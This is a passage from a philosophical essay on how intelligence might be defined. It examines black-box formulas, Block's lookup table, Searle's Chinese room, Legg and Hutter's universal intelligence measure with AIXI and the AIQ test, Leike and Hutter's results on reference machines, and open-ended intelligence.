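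K and P are both calculated as 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between two descriptions of the world. A perfect match has d = 0 and scores 1, while a distance of 3 scores 0.25. If β and γ are both 1, a system with P = 0.5 that takes one second gets 0.5 for planning, while a system with a better plan, P = 0.8, that takes two seconds gets 0.4. Changing β or γ would not reverse this order, because it multiplies both scores by the same amount. The weights can change the overall ranking when one system plans better and another knows more, and the definition does not determine which weights are right.

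The formula also conflicts with the stated aim of using only what an observer can see from outside. K compares the system's internal model with the world, and P requires the system to have a goal. An observer might infer both from behaviour, but different models and goals can produce the same behaviour, so the score would depend on the observer's guess.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia admit that they do not know how to measure the main terms. An observer's knowledge of the world is incomplete, and comparing a plan with the observer's own may be the only practical way to judge it. They conclude that an absolute test is likely impossible and that a test relative to the observer's intelligence is probably the best available. Since the observer is a person, the measurement still relies on the human standard that they removed from the definition.

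### Life as computation

The AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025) bases a functional view of intelligence on the history of computing. In 1936 Turing described a universal machine that can read a description of any other computing machine and compute whatever that machine would. The same function can therefore be computed with silicon chips, cogs and gears, or pencil and paper. Agüera y Arcas concludes that if intelligence is a function in this sense, a system that successfully imitates intelligence is intelligent.

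Agüera y Arcas extends the idea to life through the work of the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1940s von Neumann reasoned that an organism able to reproduce must contain instructions for building itself, a mechanism that carries them out, and a way to copy them. Biologists later found the instructions in DNA and the mechanism in ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins. Von Neumann's constructor is a universal Turing machine made of the same kind of matter it manipulates, so Agüera y Arcas regards life as computational.

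He also argues that living things depend on functions that can be carried out in several ways. Human cells make ATP, the molecule that carries energy, by one chemical pathway that uses oxygen and another that does not. The rest of the body works with either, as long as ATP arrives and waste does not build up. Likewise, a cochlear implant does an inner ear's job if it turns sound into the right nerve signals. He ends by counting everything functional, including technology, as part of a larger living system that is purposive and intelligent.

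In his book *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas treats prediction as fundamental to brains and to life. The essay explains this idea through modelling. Organisms learn the regularities that matter to their survival. For example, a creature that has learned the colour of ripe fruit can expect sweetness before it takes a bite. Other creatures are harder to model because they are modelling the observer in return. Agüera y Arcas attributes much of the growth of intelligence in birds, whales and primates to the problem of modelling others, and thinks that a creature that does this also comes to model itself.

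His argument moves too quickly from an organ's function in the body to a mathematical function that a computer can calculate. A program might calculate exactly what a kidney would do with a patient's blood, but the patient would still need dialysis. The philosopher John Searle similarly argued that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to make anyone wet, so we should not expect a simulation of mental processes to have mental processes.

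Whether simulating a function amounts to performing it depends on what the function produces. Kidneys produce clean blood and storms produce rain, and a calculation produces neither. But arithmetic produces a number, so a simulated sum is a sum. Likewise, a program that simulates choosing a chess move produces a move that the opponent has to answer. Much of what people mean by intelligence, including planning, diagnosis and proof, seems closer to arithmetic than to rain. Searle's comparison is more persuasive for feeling, which may be more like wetness than like a sum.

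Agüera y Arcas also answers people who accept that brains compute but think that AI computes in the wrong way. Supporters of "good old-fashioned AI" held that reasoning requires explicit rules and symbols. He replies that modern neural networks reason without them, and that biological brains do not seem to contain them either. The physicist David Deutsch claims instead that human brains have a universal capacity for reasoning which nobody yet understands well enough to program. Agüera y Arcas considers this more defensible, but expects it to become hard to maintain once AI clearly adds to human knowledge, which in 2025 he thought would happen soon.

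The neural networks refute the claim that reasoning needs explicit symbols, but they don't show that every way of producing the right behaviour is equally good. Agüera y Arcas says that nobody talks about "fruit zombies", which pick out fruit in a forest without recognising it, because recognising fruit means being able to pick it out. But a robot with a map, made by somebody else, of every ripe fruit in the forest could pick the same fruit without being able to tell an apple from a pine cone.

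### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a conversational version of that robot. Before attacking the definition, Block improved it by removing the judge that a Turing test relies on, because judges are easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, was so convincing that its creator's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block's improved definition of conversational intelligence was the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. He said "capacity" because a paralysed person, or a clever person pretending to be stupid, has it even when they don't give sensible replies.

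Block then imagined a team of programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. To keep those replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on.

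The lookup machine meets the definition, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. A machine with its own means of learning and solving problems would be different, so Block does not claim that a machine's intelligence always belongs to its makers. He adds that the lookup machine would be just as stupid if it had come about by accident, because it does almost no processing. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

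The obvious reply is that the machine would need too much memory. Suppose a questioner can choose from only ten remarks at each turn, and the machine stores one reply for each possible history. It needs 10 replies for one turn, 10 + 100 = 110 for two, and 1,111,110 for six. A memory that holds 10<sup>15</sup> replies is too small for fifteen turns. Block instead assumes 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences and 100 sentences in an hour, which makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible strings. Storing a single reply for each sequence of 50 remarks would reduce this to about 10<sup>750</sup>, still far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

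Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, he says, that would be enough to refute it. But paper clips exist, so a biologist using that definition would misclassify real objects, whereas nobody will ever misclassify Block's machine. Coelho Mollo relies on this difference in *Intelligent Behaviour*, where he offers scientists a working characterisation rather than a strict definition: an intelligent system is one whose behaviour is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive often enough. He expects this to fail in a few contrived cases, but thinks the failures do no harm if it works for real animals and machines.

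That reply is good against the full table but weaker against Block's smaller variants. People in long conversations misread sentences, get bored and stop listening. A modest number of stored conversations and some of ELIZA's tricks might therefore be enough for a machine to do as well as most people. A scientist could meet a system like that in practice, and a short test of its behaviour would not expose it.

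#### Adding limits on memory and time

One way to repair the definition is to limit the resources a system can use. Newell and Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each step multiplies the work. Following them, the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly while avoiding this explosion.

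Block first answers that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on internal processing. He also sees a dilemma in the word "averts". If it means avoiding explosive methods altogether, people may fail the condition, since human brains may use such methods on problems small enough to manage. If it means only delaying the explosion for long enough, some version of his machine may pass. Finally, he objects that the condition is ad hoc and that someone may always find another counterexample.

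He is right that behaviour alone is then no longer sufficient, but this is a small concession, because a limit on memory refers to the inside of a system without requiring neurons, symbols or any resemblance to a person. The dilemma also doesn't seem serious if the limit is an actual number. The full table would need so much storage that any remotely realistic limit would exclude it, while a human brain would fit easily. Small tables with tricks may still pass, but they would fail longer and more varied tests.

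The limit has to include memory. Sritriratanarak and Garcia penalise only slowness, which counts against a system that searches through every possibility. A lookup table is fast because it follows only one branch for each remark. They agree with Block that a table can have perfect skill and no intelligence, and they could say that it scores nothing for learning. But from outside, the table would seem to learn. If a questioner teaches it an invented word, its stored conversations include some in which Aunt Bertha uses that word correctly half an hour later.

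### Too narrow or too generous

Block's other objection, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, is that a theory that avoids liberalism (granting minds to things that have none) may fall into chauvinism (denying minds to things that have them). He thinks functional definitions cannot avoid both errors, because they have to describe a system's inputs and outputs somehow.

A definition that describes inputs and outputs as nerve impulses excludes every machine and any creature without nerves. One that describes them as movements of arms and legs excludes snakes, and also a badly burned patient who can communicate only through electrical signals from the brain. The alternative is to leave the inputs and outputs unspecified and require only that they have the right causal relations to each other and to the inner states. Block imagines a rich sheikh who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges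 its credits, debits and growth rates so that their relations match those in his own mind. Bolivia's economy would then have a mind under this definition, which Block thinks is impossible.

He presents this as a challenge to functionalists, not a conclusive refutation. For intelligence, they can answer it fairly well by describing inputs and outputs in terms of the task. A chess move is the same move on a wooden board, by post or in a radio signal, so the description "gives a good move in reply to a position" excludes neither snakes nor machines. This also makes the Bolivian example less absurd. Suppose someone could fix a code in advance, send in chess positions as payments and regularly get back winning moves as changes in the exchange rate. It would then be odd but not ridiculous to say that the economy played chess well, though it would still be hard to believe that it was in pain.

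Block's other examples suggest the same conclusion. In one, a robot's head contains a crowd of little men, each following one simple rule, who together make it behave exactly like a particular person. Block uses the example mainly to question whether functionalism can account for felt experience. But he says that if the little men reproduced all the processes that a scientific psychology describes, the example would cast no doubt on a functional theory of *cognitive* states.

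Block's own view that internal processing matters also risks chauvinism. He avoids it with the example of Martians who trade with us and enjoy our films but turn out to have a very different psychology. He calls it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they think. He claims only that certain kinds of processing, such as searching a giant table, cannot produce intelligence, and he leaves open how many kinds can.

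### Searle and understanding

In his Chinese room argument, Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which are meaningless marks to him. He follows the rules and passes back other marks, which are answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. But he still understands no Chinese, and a computer running the same rules as a program does nothing more than he does. He concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

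The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the system, including the rulebook and notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the entire system and still not understand Chinese. A functionalist can respond that one body now runs two systems. stevewatson.info's *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a set of lecture notes, compares this to a Mac that imitates a Windows computer. The program doing the imitating and the one it imitates can have different properties.

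Asking the man would not settle the matter, because both sides agree about what he would say. Imagination is also unreliable. Block reports that the philosopher William Lycan replied to his robot example by inviting readers to picture themselves shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a person's brain. They would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it just as absurd that anyone was having an experience. Block himself thinks that some systems run by little men following rules would be intelligent. In his view, this depends on whether the causal relations among their states mirror those among ours, and he thinks some imitations fail this condition.

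Searle's argument therefore counts more against the claim that a machine understands as people do than against the claim that it is intelligent in a functional sense. If the room receives a medical problem in Chinese and returns the right diagnosis, it has solved a difficult problem, and it is intelligent if "intelligent" means able to solve such problems. If the word also implies conscious understanding, a functional definition leaves that out, and anyone proposing one should say so. Block now raises a similar doubt about consciousness. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he argues that theorists have neglected the possibility that consciousness requires the biological processes beneath the brain's computations.

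Performance-based definitions also face an objection that does not depend on consciousness. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, argue that a test score reflects both a system's capacity and its exposure to the material. A competent adult may fail a test on tax law because they never studied it, while a model may pass because it saw the answers in training. They also object that a definition based on performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build.

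The point about exposure is sound, and it applies to any measure taken at a single moment. An evaluator can largely address it from outside the system by giving it new material and recording how much it improves. The lack of guidance seems less of a fault, since an engineer cannot learn how to design a wing from a definition of flight. Subasioglu and Subasioglu base their own alternative on human-like organisation, including the combination of several senses in a body, and Block's Martians might fail it only because they are not organised like humans.

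### The four test cases

The black-box definition gives uneven results for the thermostat, the ant colony, the chess engine and the frozen language model. Sritriratanarak and Garcia say that a simple control system, such as a thermostat, has agency, and that agency does not imply intelligence. However, their formula gives a thermostat a small positive score if the bend of its metal strip counts as a model of the room, because K, which is 1/(1 + d), stays above zero however badly a model fits the world. Sritriratanarak and Garcia accept that intelligence is a matter of degree. Coelho Mollo prefers a threshold, because saying that nearly everything is slightly intelligent is of little use to scientists.

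An ant colony scores higher if the evaluator treats the whole nest as the black box. The nest gets some credit for knowledge and learning because its scent trails improve with use, while a single ant would get much less. The formula can be applied to either and doesn't determine which to choose. The evaluator also has to supply the goal it requires, such as bringing food home quickly.

A chess engine's result depends on what counts as the world. If the world is a chessboard, the engine has a nearly perfect model and plans quickly and extremely well. If the world includes kitchens and tax offices, K is close to its minimum. In either case, an engine that does not change with experience scores nothing for learning. Sritriratanarak and Garcia compare chess engines with language models and call the skill of both partial intelligence. Coelho Mollo classes the chess computer Deep Blue as rational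 but not intelligent because it is so narrow.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia give language models credit for some knowledge, for planning answers that meet a request, and for learning new ideas "at least within the short term". A model whose weights are fixed therefore earns credit for learning only if the text it is working on counts as part of the system. For planning, the formula compares the result with the system's own goal, but when a user asks for a translation, the goal may be only the user's.

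## How does the standard definition by goals work, and does it escape the human reference?

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted one definition of intelligence that would fit people, dogs, flies and chatbots. They began by collecting existing definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70, with 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some are very short, such as one psychologist's definition of intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, and another's as the capacity to acquire capacity.

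Legg and Hutter found three features in many of these definitions. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning, planning and reasoning because they regard these as means to success. A machine might also succeed through abilities that no human has.

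Fewer definitions in the collection mention goals than that sentence suggests. The word "goal" appears in half of the AI researchers' definitions, two of the psychologists' and none of those from dictionaries and organisations. Many of the others imply a goal, since solving a problem means getting something done. But the emphasis on goals seems to come mainly from AI research, where engineers usually build a system for a purpose.

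### The formula

Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed their definition mathematically in *Universal Intelligence*. The environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent can observe cold, warm or hot, with rewards of 0, 1 and 0.3. They took the idea of rewards from animal training, where a tester can't explain a task to a dog but can feed it when it does the right thing. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle.

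Their measure, which they call universal intelligence, is:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible action |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives a probability for each observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1 |
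| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent π can expect to collect in the environment μ |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length in bits (zeros and ones) of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine" |
| 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit |
| Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> | An instruction to add up the results for every environment in E |
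| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence (Υ is the Greek capital upsilon) |

The weights are necessary because E has infinitely many members, which can't all count equally if the sum is to be finite. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well in the environments that count most.

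The limit on total reward addresses how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns they have 90 and 36, but after 1,000 turns they have 900 and 936, so which agent is better depends on the weighting. Legg and Hutter did not want a separate setting for this, so they required each environment's rewards to add up to no more than 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late rewards.

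### A worked example

This example, with invented numbers, has three environments and two agents. In the steady game, an agent earns reward by pressing the left of two buttons. In the alternating game, which Legg and Hutter also use, it has to switch buttons each time. The third environment is chess. One agent is a simple learner that repeats whatever has earned reward and never wins at chess. The other is a chess specialist that always wins at chess but presses buttons at random in the other two games, so it collects half the available reward there.

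| Environment | K | Weight | Learner: reward | Learner: weighted | Specialist: reward | Specialist: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady game | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alternating game | 2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Chess | 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| **Total** | | | **1.7** | **0.65** | **2.0** | **0.4375** |

The specialist collects more total reward, but the learner has the higher universal intelligence because it does better in the simple games. A realistic program for chess would be much longer than 4 bits. If it took 300 bits, its weight would be less than 10<sup>−90</sup>, and skill at chess would add practically nothing to any agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises the measure for this bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost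 completely on the rest.

Legg and Hutter compared some simple agents to check that the measure orders them sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. One that keeps a table of which action tends to be rewarded after each observation does better, and one that also remembers earlier turns does better still, because it can master the alternating game. The last agent improves on these by planning two turns ahead, an advantage they illustrate with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times as much as resting. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by accident.

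### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, achieves the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis and at first gives each one its weight, 2<sup>−K</sup>. As observations arrive, it rules out the environments that conflict with them and adjusts the weights of the rest. It then considers all possible futures and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.

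Legg and Hutter cite proofs that AIXI eventually performs optimally in any environment where a general agent can do so. But AIXI's top ranking doesn't independently support their measure, because they derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because K is not computable. To find the shortest program that produces some result, one would have to run all the shorter programs and see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can always tell which ones. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, but mathematicians still use the definition and keep improving their tests.

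### The 2011 approximation

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). It avoids calculating K by generating environments as random programs, with each bit chosen by coin toss. Each extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and no separate weighting is needed. An agent's AIQ is its average reward across the sampled environments.

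The AIQ test used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. It discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a turn, since these might never stop. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and each program ran twice, the second time with its rewards reversed, so an agent that acts at random has an AIQ of zero.

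Legg and Veness tested several learning programs, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. In trials of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as the researchers had expected, from lowest to highest: a random agent, an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learns slowly, while the others kept their order. The order also stayed the same after small changes to the reference machine, such as a different number of symbols on its tape.

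This shows that a workable version of the measure can rank learning programs sensibly, but the ranking may depend on the reference machine, since Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried only BF. They also tested only programs. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues ran a related test in small environments with random connections, and people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning. Legg and Veness suspect that such environments suit algorithms better than people.

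Legg and Hutter had already wondered whether humans would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The human is therefore not the standard for their measure. But if people ranked below a program that keeps a table of rewards, the measure would hardly meet Wang's requirement that a definition fit an ordinary person.

### Leike and Hutter's result

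The reference machine can be any universal Turing machine. The evaluator's choice affects K, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Legg and Veness remark that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly using lists. In the worked example, a machine with a built-in instruction for chess might give chess a complexity of 1 and the steady game a complexity of 4. The specialist would then score about 0.66 and the learner about 0.26, which reverses their order.

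Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This does little harm to prediction, since a predictor makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, and the weights of different environments can change by different amounts. An agent also has more trouble than a predictor correcting a bad start, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor finds out what happened whatever it guessed.

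Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. They used a version of the measure that discounts later rewards and covers a slightly larger class of environments. In their terms, a universal weighting gives every environment in the class some positive weight. Choosing a reference machine is a way of choosing such a weighting. They proved two results for any margin ε above zero, however small:

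- For any agent that a computer could run, some universal weighting puts its score within ε of the maximum.
- For any AIXI, some universal weighting gives it a score of at most ε, while the maximum score is at least 1 − ε.

An agent that does nothing at all can therefore come as close to the top as one likes.

To prove the second result, Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. They give this environment a weight of 1 − ε and share the remaining ε among all the others. If ε is 0.001, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

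The first result uses an imagined environment that behaves normally as long as an agent follows a particular rule, but gives zero reward forever once the agent breaks it. If this environment has enough weight, AIXI will follow the rule unless it already expects very little future reward. It never learns whether the threat was real, because it would have to break the rule to find out. AIXI has the maximum score for that weighting, and an agent that simply follows the rule scores almost the same.

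Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in these proofs unnatural, so the results don't show that an evaluator who picks an ordinary machine will get absurd rankings. But it is hard to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find the machines that others can simulate most easily, but the calculation has no solution. Another proposal accepts a machine only if a short program can translate between it and some standard machine. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

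Legg and Hutter claimed in 2007 that universal intelligence "does not depend on any subjective criteria", although they admitted that changing the reference machine could change how agents compare. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Given Leike and Hutter's proof, the measure is objective only relative to a machine that somebody has chosen. Switching machines can reverse the order of two agents. Most measuring scales also involve a convention, but a harmless one, since switching from Fahrenheit to kelvin never makes the colder of two rooms the warmer one.

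Legg and Hutter also claimed that the measure is not anthropocentric, and this claim is easier to defend. A reference machine can be arbitrary without favouring humans, and BF wasn't designed around human abilities. Human interests may still guide the choice of machine. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, because we want agents that can deal with real problems. An evaluator who follows this advice would have to decide which problems are typical of the real world, and would probably choose many that matter to people.

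### Manski's objection to Occam's razor

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the econometricians Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but they reject its use of Occam's razor. They consider "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They write that simple and complex things exist together in nature, as when elementary particles combine to form molecules and planets.

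The complaint about vagueness is only partly fair, because K defines complexity exactly once an evaluator has chosen a reference machine. The other complaint is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter can say that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given number, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows if their infinite sum is to be finite. Legg and Hutter also say that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure, because the theorem assumes that all environments are equally likely and the measure weights them unequally. But neither point determines how fast the weights should shrink, or whether a 10-bit environment should outweigh a 50-bit one.

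Dominitz and Manski add that averaging over weighted environments is only one reasonable way to judge decisions. The maximin rule compares the agents' worst results. In the worked example, the specialist never scores below 0.5, while the learner scores 0 at chess, so maximin favours the specialist. The minimax-regret rule compares the most each agent can fall short of the best available result. If the two agents are the only options, that is 0.4 for the specialist and 1 for the learner, so this rule also favours the specialist.

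Neither rule could simply replace the average in Legg and Hutter's definition. E includes an environment that never gives any reward, so every agent's worst result is zero. E also includes, for every agent, an environment that punishes its most likely first action, so comparing the largest shortfalls wouldn't help much either. These rules are useful only for a limited set of environments. Dominitz and Manski think choosing a realistic set is a large part of intelligence, although they concede that "realistic" is hard to define.

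### Assumptions about agents

Legg and Hutter's formula never mentions humans, but it contains other assumptions.

The standard definition by goals requires the evaluator to decide in advance what belongs to the agent and what belongs to its environment. If a person uses a notebook, the evaluator could count the notes as part of her memory or part of her surroundings, and her score may depend on that choice. Weinbaum and Veitas object more fundamentally that intelligence can operate before any distinct agent or goal exists.

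In Legg and Hutter's definition, the reward comes from the environment, although they admit that the universe has no built-in reward for anyone. In humans, the pain of touching something hot arises inside the body, so they wonder whether reward should belong to the agent. But an agent in full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum, which they compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they made it part of the environment to keep the formula simple.

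Each reward is one number, so somebody has to put different kinds of success on one scale. In the temperature example, hot is worth 0.3 and cold is worth 0, but a person who tolerates heat poorly might prefer the opposite. The final score is also one number, so two agents can get the same score by succeeding in completely different environments.

Other well-known definitions are partly similar. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives. This is close to Legg and Hutter's sentence without the wide range of environments, and it provides no way to compare machines with different objectives. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His version doesn't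 need a numerical reward, but he defines superintelligence by comparison with human performance, which brings back the human scale. Eric Drexler considers goal-based definitions too narrow.

### Is a goal necessary?

Legg and Hutter give a practical reason for including goals in their definition. They allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense but have no objective, or no wish to affect its surroundings. But its intelligence would then be unobservable and, they write, "of no practical consequence".

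This is a good argument that an observer needs some standard of success, but it does not show that the system must have a goal of its own. An official can judge a hospital supply network without assuming that it wants anything. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't require the agent to want anything either. They say that π could be any rule, even one that prints the digits of √e. Such an agent would still have a score even though it pursues no reward. The goal in the formula belongs to the environment, and so to whoever designed or selected that environment.

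The formula also leaves out how an agent works inside, and Legg and Hutter say they do not care. If Block's lookup table could solve a huge range of problems, they would call it intelligent. Leike and Hutter show how a table could do this by storing the actions AIXI would take over a period long enough to bring the table's score as close to AIXI's as one likes.

Legg and Hutter regard any limit on computing resources as superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. This supports giving no extra credit for a small brain, but it gives little support for allowing a memory larger than the universe.

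### The four test cases

A thermostat fits the formula because it has an input and an output. It does well in an environment that rewards a warm room, but it receives no reward signal, so it cannot adapt to any other environment. It would score zero on Legg and Veness's test, the same as an agent that acts at random. It would behave the same way when a program's rewards were reversed, so its gains in one run would cancel its losses in the other.

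For an ant colony, the evaluator again has to choose whether the agent is a single ant or the whole colony. The scent trails and the other ants are part of a single ant's environment, but if the agent is the colony, the trails could be either its memory or its surroundings. The choice also affects the reward, since food that reaches the nest is a more natural reward for the colony than for the ant that carried it. The colony would probably do better than a single ant in environments that involve finding short routes.

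Legg and Hutter expect the chess engine Deep Blue to score below the simple agent that keeps a table of rewards, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns in anything except chess. They add that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers adapted it. This ranking is reasonable as a measure of generality, but it is odd as a ranking of intelligence in the everyday sense, since the simple agent can do hardly anything that people would find impressive.

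A language model with fixed parameters is less of a problem for Legg and Hutter's definition than for definitions that require lasting learning. In their formula, every agent is a fixed rule that takes the whole history and gives the next action, so learning means only that a longer history leads to better actions. The model can learn in this sense if the text it receives includes its earlier actions and their rewards. It would begin to fail when the history became too long for it to process. It would also score poorly if it did not use the rewards in its text to choose its actions, even if it was very good at translating or writing code on request.

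## Can there be intelligence without a given goal or a single agent?

To use Legg and Hutter's formula, an evaluator must start with an agent, an environment separate from it, and a reward that somebody has already chosen, though none of these has to be human. Some writers do without part of this arrangement. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, believe that intelligence produces agents and goals. Pei Wang defines intelligence by the conditions a system works under rather than the reward it earns. The biologist Michael Levin keeps goals but finds them in cells and tissues as well as in whole animals.

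### Open-ended intelligence

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, criticise the usual diagram of an agent and its environment, with arrows between them for observations and actions, because it leaves out how the agent came to exist. Evolution and development first have to form a boundary between an animal and its surroundings, and Weinbaum and Veitas think that forming it may itself take a kind of intelligence. The diagram also assumes a goal, so it applies only after something has settled which problem needs solving. Weinbaum and Veitas reject as absurd the idea that a universal goal could remove this limit, because anything an agent did for one part of such a goal would harm another part.

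They also object, less convincingly, that the agent in the diagram can learn about its environment but cannot really change it, which would exclude environments that contain other agents with developing goals. An environment in Legg and Hutter's formula can respond to everything that has happened so far, so it can contain other agents that learn and change their plans, as long as a computer could simulate them. But the formula cannot represent two agents merging into one, or a new agent forming where there was none.

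Weinbaum and Veitas's alternative, open-ended intelligence, is the process by which interacting elements coordinate and form new individuals. They base it on individuation, the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's term for how something becomes a distinct individual. Simondon saw an individual as a temporarily stable stage in this process, which can always start again.

The main example is an argument between two people who have to act together. Suppose two neighbours share a leaking roof. One wants to patch it and the other wants to replace it, so at first they have no joint plan. What each says affects what the other can sensibly say next, and their wish to persuade each other keeps the argument going. If they agree to replace the roof, split the cost and inspect it every spring, the pair has become a small agent with a goal neither had at the start. The process can also fail if they find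 they disagree even more than they thought and stop talking. Unsettled points may restart the argument later.

Weinbaum and Veitas describe the mechanism as a chain, S<sub>1</sub> → O<sub>1</sub> → S<sub>2</sub> → O<sub>2</sub> → …, in which each S is a structure and each O is an operation that changes it. In the example, the structures are what the neighbours have agreed so far, and the operations are their remarks. This agreement limits what they can usefully say next, and their remarks change it in turn. Weinbaum and Veitas think that similar processes happen among neurons, cells, people and organisations, and that the groups formed at one level become the members of groups at the next.

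The example shows how a process can produce a new goal, but not how intelligence could exist without any goals, since both neighbours wanted a dry house from the start. Weinbaum and Veitas can reply that each neighbour is also a product of individuation, having developed from a single cell. At the lowest level, their account requires only elements that affect one another, and these elements need no goals or values. But then it is hard to see how intelligence differs from self-organisation. Molecules that form a crystal also affect one another and settle into a structure, and few people would call that intelligent.

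Weinbaum and Veitas sketch a measure that might help to separate the two. Its first part, integration, is the sum of the elements' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole group. Suppose four switches are each equally likely to be on or off, so each has one bit of uncertainty. If they switch independently, the group has four bits, and its integration is 4 − 4 = 0. If they always match, the group has one bit, and its integration is 4 − 1 = 3. A group whose members all do the same thing is not very interesting, so the measure also includes "operational complexity", which is how many different behaviours the group can produce.

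This sketch is far from a working measure. Weinbaum and Veitas do not specify how to combine the two parts, and their formula for operational complexity does not match their description of it. They write that fully independent elements have the highest operational complexity, but the formula adds up the information that parts of the group share with the rest, which is zero for independent elements. They acknowledge that statistics about signals do not capture what the signals mean to people, and that it may not be possible to quantify individuation in general. They also expect open-ended intelligence to be hard to put to use, because nobody can foresee what it will produce.

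### Adaptation under scarcity

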